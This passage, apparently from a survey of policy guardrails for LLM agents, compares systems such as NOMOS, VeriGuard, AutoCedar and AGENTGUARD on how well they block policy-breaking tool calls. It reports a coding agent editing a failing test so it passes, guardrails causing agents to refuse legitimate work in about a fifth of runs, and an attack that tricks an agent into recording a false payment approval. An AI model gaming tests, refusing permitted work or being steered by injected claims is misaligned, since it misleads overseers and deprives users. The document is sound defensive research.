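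- Self-blocking: NOMOS removes any tool that can lift the rule's own block. This repairs the authentication rule. The two lookup tools become available at once, and ten others stay blocked until the agent has used one of them.
- Contradictions: if two rules require an order to have different statuses before the same tool can run, NOMOS removes the tool from both.

The basic economy rule passes all of these checks. Its condition is on the list, its tool exists, and its predicate reads only `reservation_id`, an argument the tool accepts. The self-blocking check has nothing to remove because no tool can lift the block, and no other rule contradicts this one. The rule still blocks cabin upgrades that the policy allows, because none of the checks compares the rule with the policy's meaning.

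| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from five extractions | 79 | 53 |
| Repaired: rule blocks the tool that satisfies it | 0 | 4 |
| Repaired: confirmation required for read-only tools | 5 | 0 |
| Predicate reads an argument that the tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
| Rejected: no tool can ever lift the block | 5 | 0 |
| Rejected: rule covers every tool | 11 | 2 |
| All structural defects | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |
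| Rejected: too few votes | 3 | 1 |
| Duplicates merged | 42 | 45 |
| Rules enforced | 10 | 5 |

Repaired candidates go on to the vote, so some candidates are counted twice across the rows. The percentages also include some mistakes several times, because the candidates come from five readings of the same text. For example, the four self-blocking candidates in retail probably come from one misreading repeated in four extractions. No candidate named a nonexistent tool, so checking only for invented tool names would have found nothing.

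### What happens without the checks

Yu and colleagues tested what the checks prevent by saving one set of candidate rules for each domain and compiling it repeatedly with different checks switched off. All 8 airline rules and all 4 retail rules could function when every check was on, but 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules compiled without any checks could not. Switching off only the self-blocking check brought back the authentication deadlock.

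The researchers count a rule as unable to function if it blocks its own remedy, can never lift its block, or reads an argument that the tool lacks. The checks remove these same faults, so a count of zero with every check on is expected. The experiment is better evidence of how often a model produces such faults than of whether the remaining rules are correct.

Faulty rules also appeared when the researchers used a stronger model, a leading commercial one, for the extraction. Six of its 91 candidate rules used an argument that their tool does not have. Another rule required authentication for all 14 airline tools and would have refused every call. NOMOS caught this rule because it repeats most of its checks whenever it loads a rule file, including files that people have edited by hand.

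A rule can also do nothing because it looks for an argument under the wrong name. In the version of NOMOS for AgentDojo, a rule that forbids an action never fires if the argument it checks is absent. One predicate tests for an unknown recipient by reading an argument called `recipient`, but the email tool in two of the test suites calls that argument `recipients`. On the Slack tasks, which had similar mismatches, attackers succeeded in 15 of 105 attempts, each time because a rule didn't fire.

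NOMOS can repair such a rule by replacing its predicate with a broader one that blocks any target the user did not name. This repair stopped all 15 attacks but cut the completion rate of ordinary Slack tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%, because those tasks often involve channels and links that the agent finds by reading messages.

### Replaying rules over recorded conversations

Yu and colleagues look for rules that function but block legitimate work by replaying recorded conversations of an unguarded agent. For each pair of a rule and a tool, software calculates what share of the tool's calls the rule would have blocked in runs that completed their task. If the share is at least 90%, it flags the pair for repair. The replay requires no model calls or new tests.

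Checking rules against successful runs proved useful during development on the telecom tasks. The policy says to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. It would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. The rule had passed every static check. Using a fixed list of conditions does not prevent this kind of error, because a model can still pick the wrong one.

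The same predicate also guarded `resume_line`, the tool that restores a suspended phone line, and refused none of its 44 calls. Deleting the whole rule would have removed a sensible restriction, so the researchers repair individual pairs of predicate and tool.

The replay flagged none of the airline and retail rules, even though they would have refused many calls. In successful airline runs, the confirmation rule would have refused five of six bookings, and the rules together would have refused 31 of 43 flight changes. Most of these refusals arise because NOMOS lets each "yes" cover only one change, while the unguarded agent often made several; a live agent can ask the user again. However, 15 of the refused flight changes were cabin-only changes that the basic economy rule blocks, some of them wrongly. These were about a third of the calls to the tool, far below the 90% threshold for flagging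 a rule. The replay is therefore good at finding rules that block nearly every call, but it is likely to miss a rule that wrongly blocks a smaller share.

Mondl and colleagues treat a high block rate in their Cedar replay as a sign of good coverage, but Yu and colleagues, who look only at successful runs, treat a high rate as a warning.

### NOMOS's results on airline and retail tasks

Yu and colleagues measured violations using hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail, that were separate from the rules NOMOS enforces. The agent ran on Gemma 4 26B, a small open model.

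| | Airline, no guardrail | Airline, NOMOS | Retail, no guardrail | Retail, NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls that ran | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls that broke a rule | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |
| Violation rate if one "yes" may cover several changes | 36.8% | 2.6% | 13.6% | 5.3% |
| Pass^1 | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Pass^4 | 21.2% | 34.4% | 24.6% | 22.8% |
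| Runs that succeeded without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

With the guardrail, the airline agent made a third as many changes but completed more tasks, so NOMOS did not reduce violations merely by stopping useful work. The gain in Pass^4 is statistically significant. In retail, the small losses in task success are not significant, and the gain in violation-free runs nearly disappears if one "yes" can count as approval for several changes. The same airline rules also cut violations sharply with a second agent model.

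The hand-written rules are an imperfect measure too. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged a sample of 160 calls, it agreed with the rules about half the time, no better than chance. The researchers traced 77 disagreements on the clauses that the rules cover. The records showed that Claude was wrong in 30 of them, and another 43 came from different readings of the confirmation clause. Three were violations that the hand-written rules had missed, and one remained unresolved. The researchers added two retail rules to address the three misses. This raised the measured violation rate under NOMOS from 3.3% to 6.9%, because NOMOS had no rule for either clause.

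Those two clauses account for 21 of the 40 remaining retail violations. NOMOS extracted candidate rules from 6 of the airline policy's 8 sections and 8 of the retail policy's 12, and operators get no warning when the model skips a clause.

NOMOS's ten airline rules also performed at least as well as hand-written ones. The agent's Pass^1 was 47.6% with NOMOS's rules and 42.8% with the 16 hand-written rules, a significant difference. Its Pass^5 was 32.0% with NOMOS's rules and 28.0% with the hand-written ones, which was not a significant difference. Scores with the commercial model's rules fell in between. A test with 50 tasks could easily miss a moderate difference, but these results don't suggest that writing rules by hand is worth the extra labor for a policy of this length.

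### Faults that NOMOS's checks cannot find

NOMOS tests each rule for deadlock separately, so it misses deadlocks that two rules cause only in combination. Suppose one rule blocks tool A until the agent has used tool B, and another blocks B until the agent has used A. Each rule passes because, on its own, it leaves the agent free to use the tool that would lift the block. With both rules in force, the agent can use neither tool. Yu and colleagues built such a pair from their own predicates, and NOMOS loaded it without reporting a problem.

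The checks also don't show whether a predicate matches the meaning of its clause. Agreement with hand-written rules is weak evidence that it does. In the unguarded airline runs, NOMOS's rules would have refused 228 state-changing calls, and the hand-written rules would have refused all 228 too. But both sets wrongly block cabin upgrades on basic economy tickets, because the person who wrote the hand-written rules attached the same predicate to the same tool. Excluding such cabin-only changes would lower the unguarded violation rate from 66.3% to 63.5%.

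### VeriGuard: proving that code meets a contract

A proof can compare a rule with a statement of what the rule should do. In VeriGuard, by Miculicich and colleagues, a model writes the policy as a Python function that takes named arguments and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A model also writes a contract for the function. Its preconditions state what must be true of the arguments, and its postconditions state what must then be true of the result. The standard notation is

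{C_pre} p {C_post},

which means that if the preconditions hold when function p starts, the postconditions hold when it ends. For the basic economy sentence, a precondition could be that `cabin` contains one of the airline's cabin names. A postcondition could be that the result is "deny" whenever the cabin is basic economy and the flights change.

Before the proof, a model lists ambiguities in the policy as questions for the user. An airline could then decide, for example, whether a customer may upgrade a basic economy ticket and then change the flight. If no user is available, the model chooses the most plausible reading. Next, a model writes tests and revises the function until the tests pass or the attempts run out. Finally, Nagini, a program verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function meets the contract. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and can revise the function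 or the contract.

Unlike a set of tests, the proof covers every input that the preconditions allow. In the airline example, the proof would fail if the function checked for "economy" instead of "basic_economy", even if no test involved a basic economy ticket. But a model writes both the function and the contract, so if it made the same mistake in both, the proof would succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is only as reliable as a person's check that the contract matches the policy.

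The proof also assumes that the function's arguments are correct. At run time, a model fills them in, and it reads the agent's own output, which NOMOS ignores. If an attacker tricked the agent into stating that the customer had approved a payment, the model might record the approval as a fact, and the function would allow the payment, as its contract requires.

### VeriGuard's results

Agent Security Bench is a collection of attacks on agents in ten settings, such as finance and commerce. With each of four models, VeriGuard cut the average attack success rate on this benchmark to zero, from between 50% and 64%. A simpler guardrail, which prompts a model to check directly whether an action complies, also reached zero, but agents completed more of their tasks under VeriGuard. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they completed 63.3% under VeriGuard and 40.2% under the simpler guardrail. With Claude Sonnet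 4, they completed 85.1% and 68.3%.

VeriGuard judged every case correctly in EICU-AC, the hospital benchmark. On Mind2Web-SC, the web benchmark, its accuracy ranged from 95.1% to 97.2% depending on the model, below the 98.4% that AGrail's developers reported. With GPT-4o, about one in eleven of its denials was wrong. Miculicich and colleagues argue that missing a violation is worse than blocking a permitted action. That is reasonable for hospital records, but less so for a shop that loses sales when permitted actions are blocked.

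These results give little evidence about the value of the proof itself. When the researchers added VeriGuard's stages one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added formal verification. The benchmark's attacks may be too easy to expose the rare errors that a proof can find. How VeriGuard responded to a violation mattered more. When it only warned the agent and asked for a new plan, 11.9% of attacks still succeeded. Also stopping the offending tool call lowered this to zero without reducing task completion.

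### AutoCedar: agreeing on the target first

If a contract can contain the same mistake as the code, one remedy is for someone to review the contract before any code exists. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) applies this to access-control policies in Cedar, the rule language that Mondl and colleagues used. Its tests cover ordinary applications, not LLM agents, but the task of turning sentences into rules is the same.

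The running example is an app where a musician shares an album. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track that is under embargo. A model first proposes the vocabulary, for example that an album has a band and a band has members. It then identifies which policy sentences apply to which requests. Being the producer is a second way to qualify for downloading, while the embargo restricts everyone. Finally, the model translates each sentence into a small Cedar condition. A person or another model reviews each piece next to its source sentence and approves or rejects it.

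Software combines the approved pieces into floors and ceilings. A floor is a set of requests that the final policy must allow, and a ceiling is the largest set that it may allow. If P is the set of download requests that the policy allows, L the union of the floors and U the ceiling, the policy must satisfy

L ⊆ P ⊆ U.

L and U are equal here because the requirements list every permitted case, so the policy must match them exactly. If the requirements left some requests open, the policy could either allow or deny those requests.

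The model writes the policy only after that, and it cannot change the target. Cedar's symbolic compiler compares the policy with the target over all possible requests and returns a counterexample if they conflict. To demonstrate this, the researchers deleted the embargo rule from a finished policy, and the compiler returned a request in which the producer downloads a track under embargo. The model receives the counterexample with an instruction to tighten the policy, or to loosen it if the policy denied a request that a floor includes. The model can try up to 20 times, and AutoCedar returns no policy if every attempt fails.

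This feedback helps a model reach a target. On 100 tasks with fixed targets, GPT-5.5 produced a passing policy for 84 when it saw the target but had only one attempt, 94 with the raw output of Cedar's tools, and all 100 with AutoCedar's instructions.

The target itself can be wrong. Vatsa and colleagues tested for this on 200 written requirements, each with a reference policy that AutoCedar did not see. AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases (89.0%), compared with 132 (66.0%) for the same model without AutoCedar. Of AutoCedar's 22 misses, three were runs that did not finish. In the other 19, the policy met its target but the target was wrong. In 17 of these, the target required the policy to allow something that the reference denies, so the typical error was a policy that granted too much access and had a formal certificate of correctness.

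The 89.0% is probably too high for real documents, because a model wrote the 200 requirements from structured specifications, which made them more explicit than most policies. On 316 requests based on three real requirements documents, AutoCedar's vocabulary could express 270, and its policies decided 268 of those correctly. Direct generation could express 253 and decided only 109 of those correctly, mainly because of its errors on one hospital system. The researchers have not yet tested AutoCedar with human reviewers, although human review is the most obvious way to catch a wrong target.

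### Translating a rule back into plain language

Another way to look for errors of meaning is to translate the finished rule back into plain language. In FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues give a model only the Datalog rule and its clause number. The model describes what the rule does, and the system compares this description with the original requirement. The model cannot repeat the requirement because it has not seen it. For the basic economy rule, an accurate description would be that the agent may not use the flight-change tool for a basic economy ticket. A reader would notice that the rule blocks too much only if they knew that the same tool also changes cabins.

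Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, add a check that needs no human reader. A model translates a sentence into logic, then back into English, and then into logic again. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they differ, the system tries to locate the faulty translation and repair it. In tests on Texas traffic and wildlife law, rules that failed this check had drifted from the wording of the law 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as those that passed, according to a model that compares the meaning of texts. The check is therefore informative, but it misses a mistake that the model makes in the first translation and preserves in the later ones, because the two formulas are still equivalent.

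### Which faults each method can catch

The table shows four methods applied to faults from the airline, retail and telecom rules. The static checks come from NOMOS, and "replay" means its test on successful recorded runs. Some entries are inferences from how the methods work, since no study has compared the methods on the same faults.

| Fault | Static checks | Tests | Proof against a specification | Replay |
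|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication rule blocks the lookup tools | Yes | If a test looks up a customer | If the specification permits the lookup | Yes |
| Payment rule reverses its clause | No | If the tests read the clause correctly | If the specification is right | Yes |
| Flight rule blocks cabin upgrades | No | If a test changes only the cabin | If the specification permits upgrades | Missed at the 90% line |
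| Two rules block each other's tools | No | If a test needs both tools | If the specification covers the sequence | If the runs use both tools |
| The model skipped a clause | No | If someone wrote a test for it | If the specification includes it | No |

Tests and proofs can find all five faults, but only if someone has stated the right behavior. A person who writes tests from the policy, without looking at the rules, is more likely to state it correctly than the model that wrote the rules. Static checks and replays of successful runs don't need such a statement, so they take little effort, but they can only find rules that cannot work or that block too much. Replaying successful runs cannot expose a rule that is too permissive, because such a rule blocks nothing in them.

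A specification can also describe the policy as a whole. In *Tether* (2026), users state a property that must always hold, such as that secret data never reaches the agent's context. A language model then tries either to prove in Lean, a proof-checking language, that the policy guarantees this property for any sequence of actions, or to find a sequence that violates it. The benchmark policy has 24 rules plus lists of exceptions, so a person could overlook how two of them interact. Users do not have to write a specification for each rule, but the proof covers only the properties they thought to state.

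Researchers can measure how well a checker finds overly permissive rules by planting faults in correct ones, a technique called mutation testing. Habib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Text2NGAC* with access rules that language models had extracted from documents about hospitals, conferences and course registration. Their checker caught 99.7% of 918 planted faults, including all 438 that widened access by damaging the structure of the rules. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers designed each kind of fault to trigger a particular check. Even so, an early version of the checker missed every unauthorized permission they added to the rules from two of the four documents, and they had to fix it.

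The checker did much worse on faults that a reader might also miss. It caught only 37.7% of those that widened access in a plausible way, and 9.2% of those that replaced a specific entity with a broader category. A rule that gives all hospital staff the access meant for doctors is structurally valid, so only a comparison with the policy can reveal the mistake. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a paper on another system of fixed rules for agents' tool calls, recommends mutation tests for this reason, along with tests that exercise every rule and scenarios written by people who did not write the rules. For the airline, one such scenario would be a basic economy customer who wants a better seat on the same flight.

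## The work people still do for each new agent

Someone has to write those test scenarios and supply the policy, the list of tools and a point of interception. Most systems also need material that fits only one agent, or a person to check what a model produced.

### What people supply to each system

In newer systems, a model usually drafts the rules and people correct them. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guardrail whose rules are written in the proof language Lean. After people corrected the drafts by hand, the airline, retail and telecom policies came to 45 rules covering 43 tools. On a second benchmark, a single policy template covers seven kinds of application, but each of the 199 tools needs a reviewed contract stating what it reads or changes. In *STAGE* (2026), a model turns the policy into a graph of steps, and people review, approve and freeze the graph before an agent uses it.

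The table leaves out the policy, the tool list and the interception point.

| System | What people prepare | What people can check before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | A specification of the agent, a checking function, and one or three worked examples | Only these inputs, because the model writes the checking code at run time |
| ToolGuard | A description of the agent's data | The clauses, their links to tools, and the example requests |
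| NOMOS | Predicates with code to evaluate them, and two tables about them | Reports of repaired, rejected and flagged rules |
| FORGE | Datalog rules, unless a model translates them | Whether the rules cover the policy and follow from it |
| PolicyGuard | Nothing more | The checklists and a file of general rules |
| PolicyGuide | Nothing more | The workflow graph |
| AutoCedar | The application's Cedar schema, if it has one | The vocabulary, the map from sentences to requests, and each condition |
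| *LEANGUARD* | Tool contracts, on one of its two benchmarks | The drafted predicates and rules |
| *STAGE* | Nothing more | The finished graph |

A short entry doesn't always mean less work. PolicyGuard's pipeline needs only the policy text and the tool list. Kang and colleagues produce its file of general rules for human review, but the verifier reads the original policy, so a reviewer who corrected a mistake in the file would not change how the guardrail behaves.

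NOMOS needs the most preparation. For the airline, retail and telecom domains, Yu and colleagues prepared 34 predicates, each with code that determines whether it is true. People still decided which facts matter and how to read them from the agent's tools, and the model matched policy sentences to those facts.

Some of this preparation can be reused. A predicate for "the user named this recipient" makes sense in many settings, though one for basic economy tickets is useful only to an airline. The compiler's list had four conditions for AgentDojo's banking tasks. For the Slack, travel and office tasks, it had six, along with a one-line table for repairing rules.

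### Moving a guardrail from a hospital to a shop

Suppose a company uses GuardAgent to protect the hospital's records agent and wants it to protect a web-shopping agent. Xiang and colleagues set up GuardAgent for both kinds of agent, so their experiments show what the company would have to change.

| Part | Hospital agent | Shopping agent | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, code generation and debugging | The same program | The same program | Carries over |
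| Language model | GPT-4, for example | GPT-4, for example | Carries over |
| Policy | Databases and columns open to each of three roles | Rules about membership, age and so on | Rewrite |
| Agent specification | Takes a role and a question, and logs reasoning, code and an answer | Takes a user profile and a task, and logs reasoning and the next click or typed text | Rewrite |
| Checking function | `CheckAccess` | `CheckRules` | Replace |
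| Worked examples | One | Three | Replace |
| Facts about the user | Job role | Age, membership, location and others | Connect to a new source |

GuardAgent can write a missing function itself, though less accurately. Someone should still replace the worked examples in its memory before customers use the new agent. If the memory holds only hospital cases, GuardAgent will retrieve one even when it is checking a purchase. Each new example must include a plan in GuardAgent's four steps, so writing one takes some understanding of the system.

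Supplying the facts about the user may take more work than the table suggests, because the web tasks came with invented user profiles. A real shop would have to fetch the customer's membership from its account system.

A new agent can also require decisions that the old policy didn't. The hospital agent's code shows which databases it needs, so there is a clear action to check, but a purchase on a website takes many clicks. If only members may shop, someone has to decide whether to block non-members from adding items to the basket or only from paying. A compiled rule would require the same decision, as well as a way to recognize when a click means "pay".

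The company then has to retest nearly everything. With GPT-4, GuardAgent allowed 4 of the 162 forbidden hospital requests but 20 of the 100 forbidden web tasks, even though it had the right function and examples for each, so the hospital result would have been a poor guide to its performance in the shop. New tests should include members who are allowed to buy, non-members who aren't, customers just above and below an age limit, and tasks to which no rule applies. The parts that carry over need less attention, but the company should still check that the program reads the new agent's logs correctly.

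### Four rules written by hand

All this preparation is worthwhile only if it beats the simple alternative, in which a programmer reads the policy and writes a few checks. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested that alternative on the airline tasks. They wrote four "gates", small Python functions that look at a proposed call and the database before anything changes. The gates refuse:

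- cancellations that the rules on fares, timing, insurance or flown flights forbid
- baggage changes that charge the wrong price or remove bags
- changes to the number of passengers
- changes to any record the agent has not yet read in the conversation

With these gates, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. A repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. The gates make no model calls, so they add almost no running cost.

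Such a simple check can help when a customer lies. In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with the gates handled this task correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16. The gate reads the booking from the database, so the false information doesn't affect the check. But on another task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

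The gates may help stronger models too. GPT-5.2 went from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues have not repeated that experiment, and the true gain could be close to zero.

They also audited five candidate gates, including one for basic economy that they left out of the final four. They counted a block as correct if the benchmark's own solution doesn't make the blocked call.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Correct blocks | Change in success without this gate (points) |
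|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | −2 |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | +6 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | +3 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | +4 |

The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, although people wrote it for a policy of only a few pages. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate produced nearly all of the benefit. It was the most accurate of the frequently used gates, but removing it from the set of five lowered success by only two points, which could be chance. The evidence is much stronger for the four gates together than for any one of them. Reddy and colleagues also wrote and tested the gates on the same 50 tasks, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks.

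### When writing rules by hand is the better choice

Yu and colleagues object that hand-written gates only move the bottleneck to the engineer who writes and maintains them. The objection is fair for a company with hundreds of tools but weaker for a single agent with a short policy, because their own compiler also needs an engineer to prepare its predicates. In their airline test, the compiled rules did at least as well as hand-written ones, so the choice depends mainly on how much engineering work each approach takes.

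Whether a generator saves time overall depends partly on the size of the policy. Suppose, using invented numbers, that writing and testing a rule by hand takes 45 minutes, reviewing a generated rule takes 15 minutes, and preparing the predicates and tables takes eight hours. The generator saves half an hour per rule, so it makes up for the preparation time at 16 rules, the number in Yu and colleagues' hand-written airline set. If the policy changes every month, the company can reuse the predicates and make up that time sooner. If reviewing a generated rule takes as long as writing one, the company never makes up the preparation time.

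Hand-written rules therefore make the most sense when a few actions could cause most of the harm, the database contains the facts needed to judge those actions, and the policy rarely changes. A company that only wants to stop forbidden cancellations can write one rule for them and test it thoroughly.

A company that controls the tool may not need a separate gate, because it can put the rule inside the tool, where it protects every agent that uses it. In the retail domain, many tools already refuse forbidden changes. When Reddy and colleagues added gates there, successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, largely because a bug in a gate blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted.

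### AutoSpec: revising rules from labelled runs

Rules need updating as agents gain new tools and users find new ways to use them. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) revises existing rules automatically, using recorded runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Each run that the rules misclassify is a counterexample. The rules are too narrow if they miss an unsafe run and too broad if they block a safe one.

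AutoSpec first applies the current rules to all the labelled runs and collects the mistakes. It then uses inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples, to look for the smallest combination of existing predicates that is true of the missed unsafe runs and false of the wrongly blocked safe ones. AutoSpec uses those predicates to propose edits, such as adding an exception or a new rule, and keeps the edit that most improves the F1 score. It repeats this until no edit helps, the score reaches a target or it runs out of rounds.

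In Ma and colleagues' example, the original rule blocks any script that makes a network call. It wrongly blocks nine scripts that only use a package manager to fetch software, so AutoSpec adds an exception. The rule also misses a script that steals a password by another route, so AutoSpec adds a second condition:

```
Start:    net_call
Round 1:  net_call AND NOT is_pkg_mgr
Round 2:  (net_call AND NOT is_pkg_mgr)
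          OR (reads_cred AND ext_host)
```

The last line covers scripts that read credentials and contact an outside computer. A person can read the result and see what changed, which is harder with a retrained classifier.

Ma and colleagues report that F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.98 for agents that run code and from 0.49 to 0.93 for simulated household robots. The tests appear to include runs that AutoSpec had already seen, although the paper presents them as unseen. The original robot rules missed 35 unsafe runs and had a recall of 32.7%, which implies that the test contained 52 unsafe runs, all of the unsafe robot runs in the data. Both final scores also match the scores on the runs that AutoSpec used to revise the rules.

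A separate test on new tasks gave better estimates of 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots. The code score may still be too high, because the model that generated the safe code examples was told to avoid triggering the security predicates.

AutoSpec leaves people with three jobs. Experts write the first rules, programmers write 16 to 24 predicates for each domain, and reviewers label the runs (291 in this study). Labelling a whole run is easier than finding the exact action that went wrong. AutoSpec cannot create predicates, so if none captures a new danger, someone has to write one. Each rule also checks only one event at a time, so to catch an agent that reads a password in one step and sends it in another, a programmer has to write a predicate that checks earlier steps.

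Ten practitioners compared AutoSpec's rules with explanations from a language model that classified the same runs. On a five-point scale, they rated AutoSpec higher for ease of understanding (4.97 vs. 3.45), ease of modification (4.83 vs. 2.73) and trust (4.80 vs. 2.77). These ratings support using readable rules, but they don't show that AutoSpec saves work compared with editing the rules by hand, because the comparison didn't include hand-editing.

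### AGENTGUARD: instructions learned from coding failures

*AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) starts from 461 reviewed coding-agent failures on 282 tasks, with the faulty action marked in each failure. It turns each failure into a rule with up to five parts: when the rule applies, what not to do, any exception, what to do instead, and the stage of the work. It then merges rules that cover the same decision, which left 15 guardrails.

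In one failure, for example, an agent that should fix a bug instead changes the failing test so that it passes. The resulting rule applies when a test has exposed a bug in the source code. The agent must then fix the code and rerun the test, without changing the test unless the task asks for it to be corrected.

These guardrails are instructions that the agent reads before it acts. The agent can ignore them because they don't intercept its tool calls, so they are not guardrails in the stricter sense of a check outside the agent.

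Dai and Wang tested the guardrails on 100 other tasks with the coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each task contained a planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file, and the agent attempted it three times with the guardrails and three times without them.

| Share of 300 runs | Without AGENTGUARD | With AGENTGUARD |
|---|---|---|
| Took an abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
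| Handled the planted problem correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| Completed all the legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Refused some legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Succeeded in every respect | 21.7% | 35.0% |

Abnormal actions fell sharply, and running costs rose by only 2.5%. But the agent refused legitimate work in nearly a fifth of its runs, and more than a quarter of runs still included an abnormal action. The refusal rate could differ in ordinary work, where most tasks contain no planted problem. All the test runs used the same code repository, so the experiment doesn't show how well the instructions work on other projects.

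People reviewed the failures before AGENTGUARD learned from them. Three reviewers then read all 600 test runs to judge the results and could see which runs included the guardrails. A team that wanted instructions for a different kind of agent would need its own collection of reviewed failures.

### AgentGuardian: rules learned from normal use

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026), an unrelated system with a similar name, records an agent during a trial period and treats everything the agent does then as legitimate. It notes which tools follow which, groups similar inputs, and generalizes each group into a text pattern and a range of normal values, such as working hours. After the trial, it allows a tool call only if the order of tools has occurred before and the input fits one of the groups.

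Abaev and colleagues tested AgentGuardian on a research assistant and an IT support agent, and it learned from 60 normal runs of each. It caught 18 of 20 harmful or misleading requests and wrongly rejected 8 of 80 normal ones. It also flagged six other normal requests in which the agent's model had made something up, such as the name of a file. They count these six separately because the agent was at fault, but the users still didn't get what they had asked for, so 14 of the 80 normal requests failed in total.

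The learned rules need review, as one that Abaev and colleagues print shows. It is supposed to let the research agent read text files only in the folders "Cars" and "AI":

```
\./(Cars/[^\s]*|AI/ai\-[^\s]*\-2025|[^\s]*)\.txt
```

The vertical bars separate three alternatives, and the last one, `[^\s]*`, matches any text without spaces, so the rule also allows `./HR/salaries.txt`. A reviewer who knows this notation would notice the mistake, which isn't visible to a manager who reads only the description.

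To use AgentGuardian, someone has to arrange a trial period with varied, legitimate use and no attacks, but nobody has to write a policy or label individual runs. Ten runs were too few, because they produced patterns that matched almost anything. IT staff may also need to review unusual inputs. This work has to be repeated for each agent. If two agents use the same file-reading tool for different jobs, AgentGuardian learns a separate policy for each.

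Normal behaviour is also a poor substitute for a policy if the agent often breaks the rules. If an airline agent regularly changed basic economy flights during the trial, AgentGuardian would learn to allow such changes. Even if the agent followed every rule during the trial, a pattern for reservation codes could not be used to distinguish basic economy bookings from others.

### Work that automation removes and work that it moves

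Models can draft rules, tests and checking code, and AutoSpec's search for better rules took about 20 seconds on a laptop. The work left for people is mostly judgment, and some of it would not exist if a programmer wrote the rules by hand.

Labelling is the clearest example, since AutoSpec and AGENTGUARD both rely on people to decide beforehand which runs were bad. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reduces this work by running tool calls in a test environment and using the results to help decide which ones broke the policy. Training data for a guard model was generated this way from 698 scenarios. People still reviewed the test sets, which came from another 254 scenarios, and the method needs an environment where the calls can run safely.

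Reviewing a generated rule can take as much expertise as writing one. Vatsa and colleagues give an example from their album-sharing app, where members of an album's band may download its tracks. A model could give each user a role called "band member". The rule would look right, but members of any band could download the album. AutoCedar's later checks can't detect the mistake, because they use the same vocabulary. A hospital could make the same error by giving every doctor access to every patient's records when the policy means only the patient's own doctors.

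Software can make ambiguous clauses easier to find, but someone with authority still has to decide what they mean. When it is unclear whether a document's list of permitted cases is complete, AutoCedar prompts the reviewer for an answer. It also records which sentence each condition came from, which should make later changes easier. If the reviewer later decides that "the producer" means only the producer of this album, the model rewrites that condition and the other approvals remain in place.

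None of these papers measures how much human time its method saves. Reddy and colleagues don't report how long their gates took to write, and neither Ma and colleagues nor Dai and Wang report the hours spent on labelling and review. Vatsa and colleagues measured preference instead of time. They asked 14 people to compare AutoCedar's policies with ones that a model wrote directly, and AutoCedar's were preferred in 82 of 98 comparisons. The closest figure is the few hours per benchmark that He and colleagues spent on Soteria's rules, but they had no other method to compare it with. A useful experiment would give two teams the same new agent and policy, have one write rules by hand and the other use a generator, and count all the hours each team spent before its guardrail passed the same tests.

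## Sharing one set of rules by checking at a common point

Much of the work of adapting guardrails to a new agent comes from differences in how agents plan, keep logs and carry out actions. A company with many agents could avoid some of this work by checking every agent's actions at a point they all pass through. A rule applied there depends on the action, not on how the agent decided to take it.

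Suppose a company wants a manager to approve every payment above $1,000. One of its agents calls a tool named `send_payment`, another pays through the bank's website, and a third runs a payment program from the command line. Whether one rule can cover all three depends on where the company puts the check.

### Three places to check an action

Many developers build agents on a framework, a library such as LangChain that runs the loop between the model and its tools. Frameworks often provide hooks, which let other code run before a tool call and block it. A gateway is a server between agents and tools that passes on only the calls it allows. The kernel, the core of the operating system, is the lowest of these three places to check an agent's actions. It handles every request from a program to open a file, start another program or use the network.

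| Where the check runs | What it can see | What can avoid it | What each agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework hook | The tool's name and arguments, and any context the framework passes on | Programs that a tool starts, and code that tampers with the hook | An adapter for its framework, and an identity |
| Gateway | Calls to the tools behind it, and their results | Local tools, and services the agent reaches directly | A connection to the gateway, and rules that use its tools' names |
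| Kernel | Programs, files and network connections | Changes inside a remote service, and harm that lies only in the content of a message | A machine the company controls, and rules with the right paths and commands |

### AgentGuard and Microsoft's toolkit

In *AgentGuard* (2026), Luo, Peng and colleagues describe a system of framework hooks that they released in May 2026. It is unrelated to AGENTGUARD, the set of instructions for coding agents. A developer adds about ten lines of code to an agent, using an adapter for LangChain, AutoGen or the OpenAI Agents SDK. Before each tool call, this code sends the call's details to a control server and then enforces the server's decision. One server can check agents on many machines.

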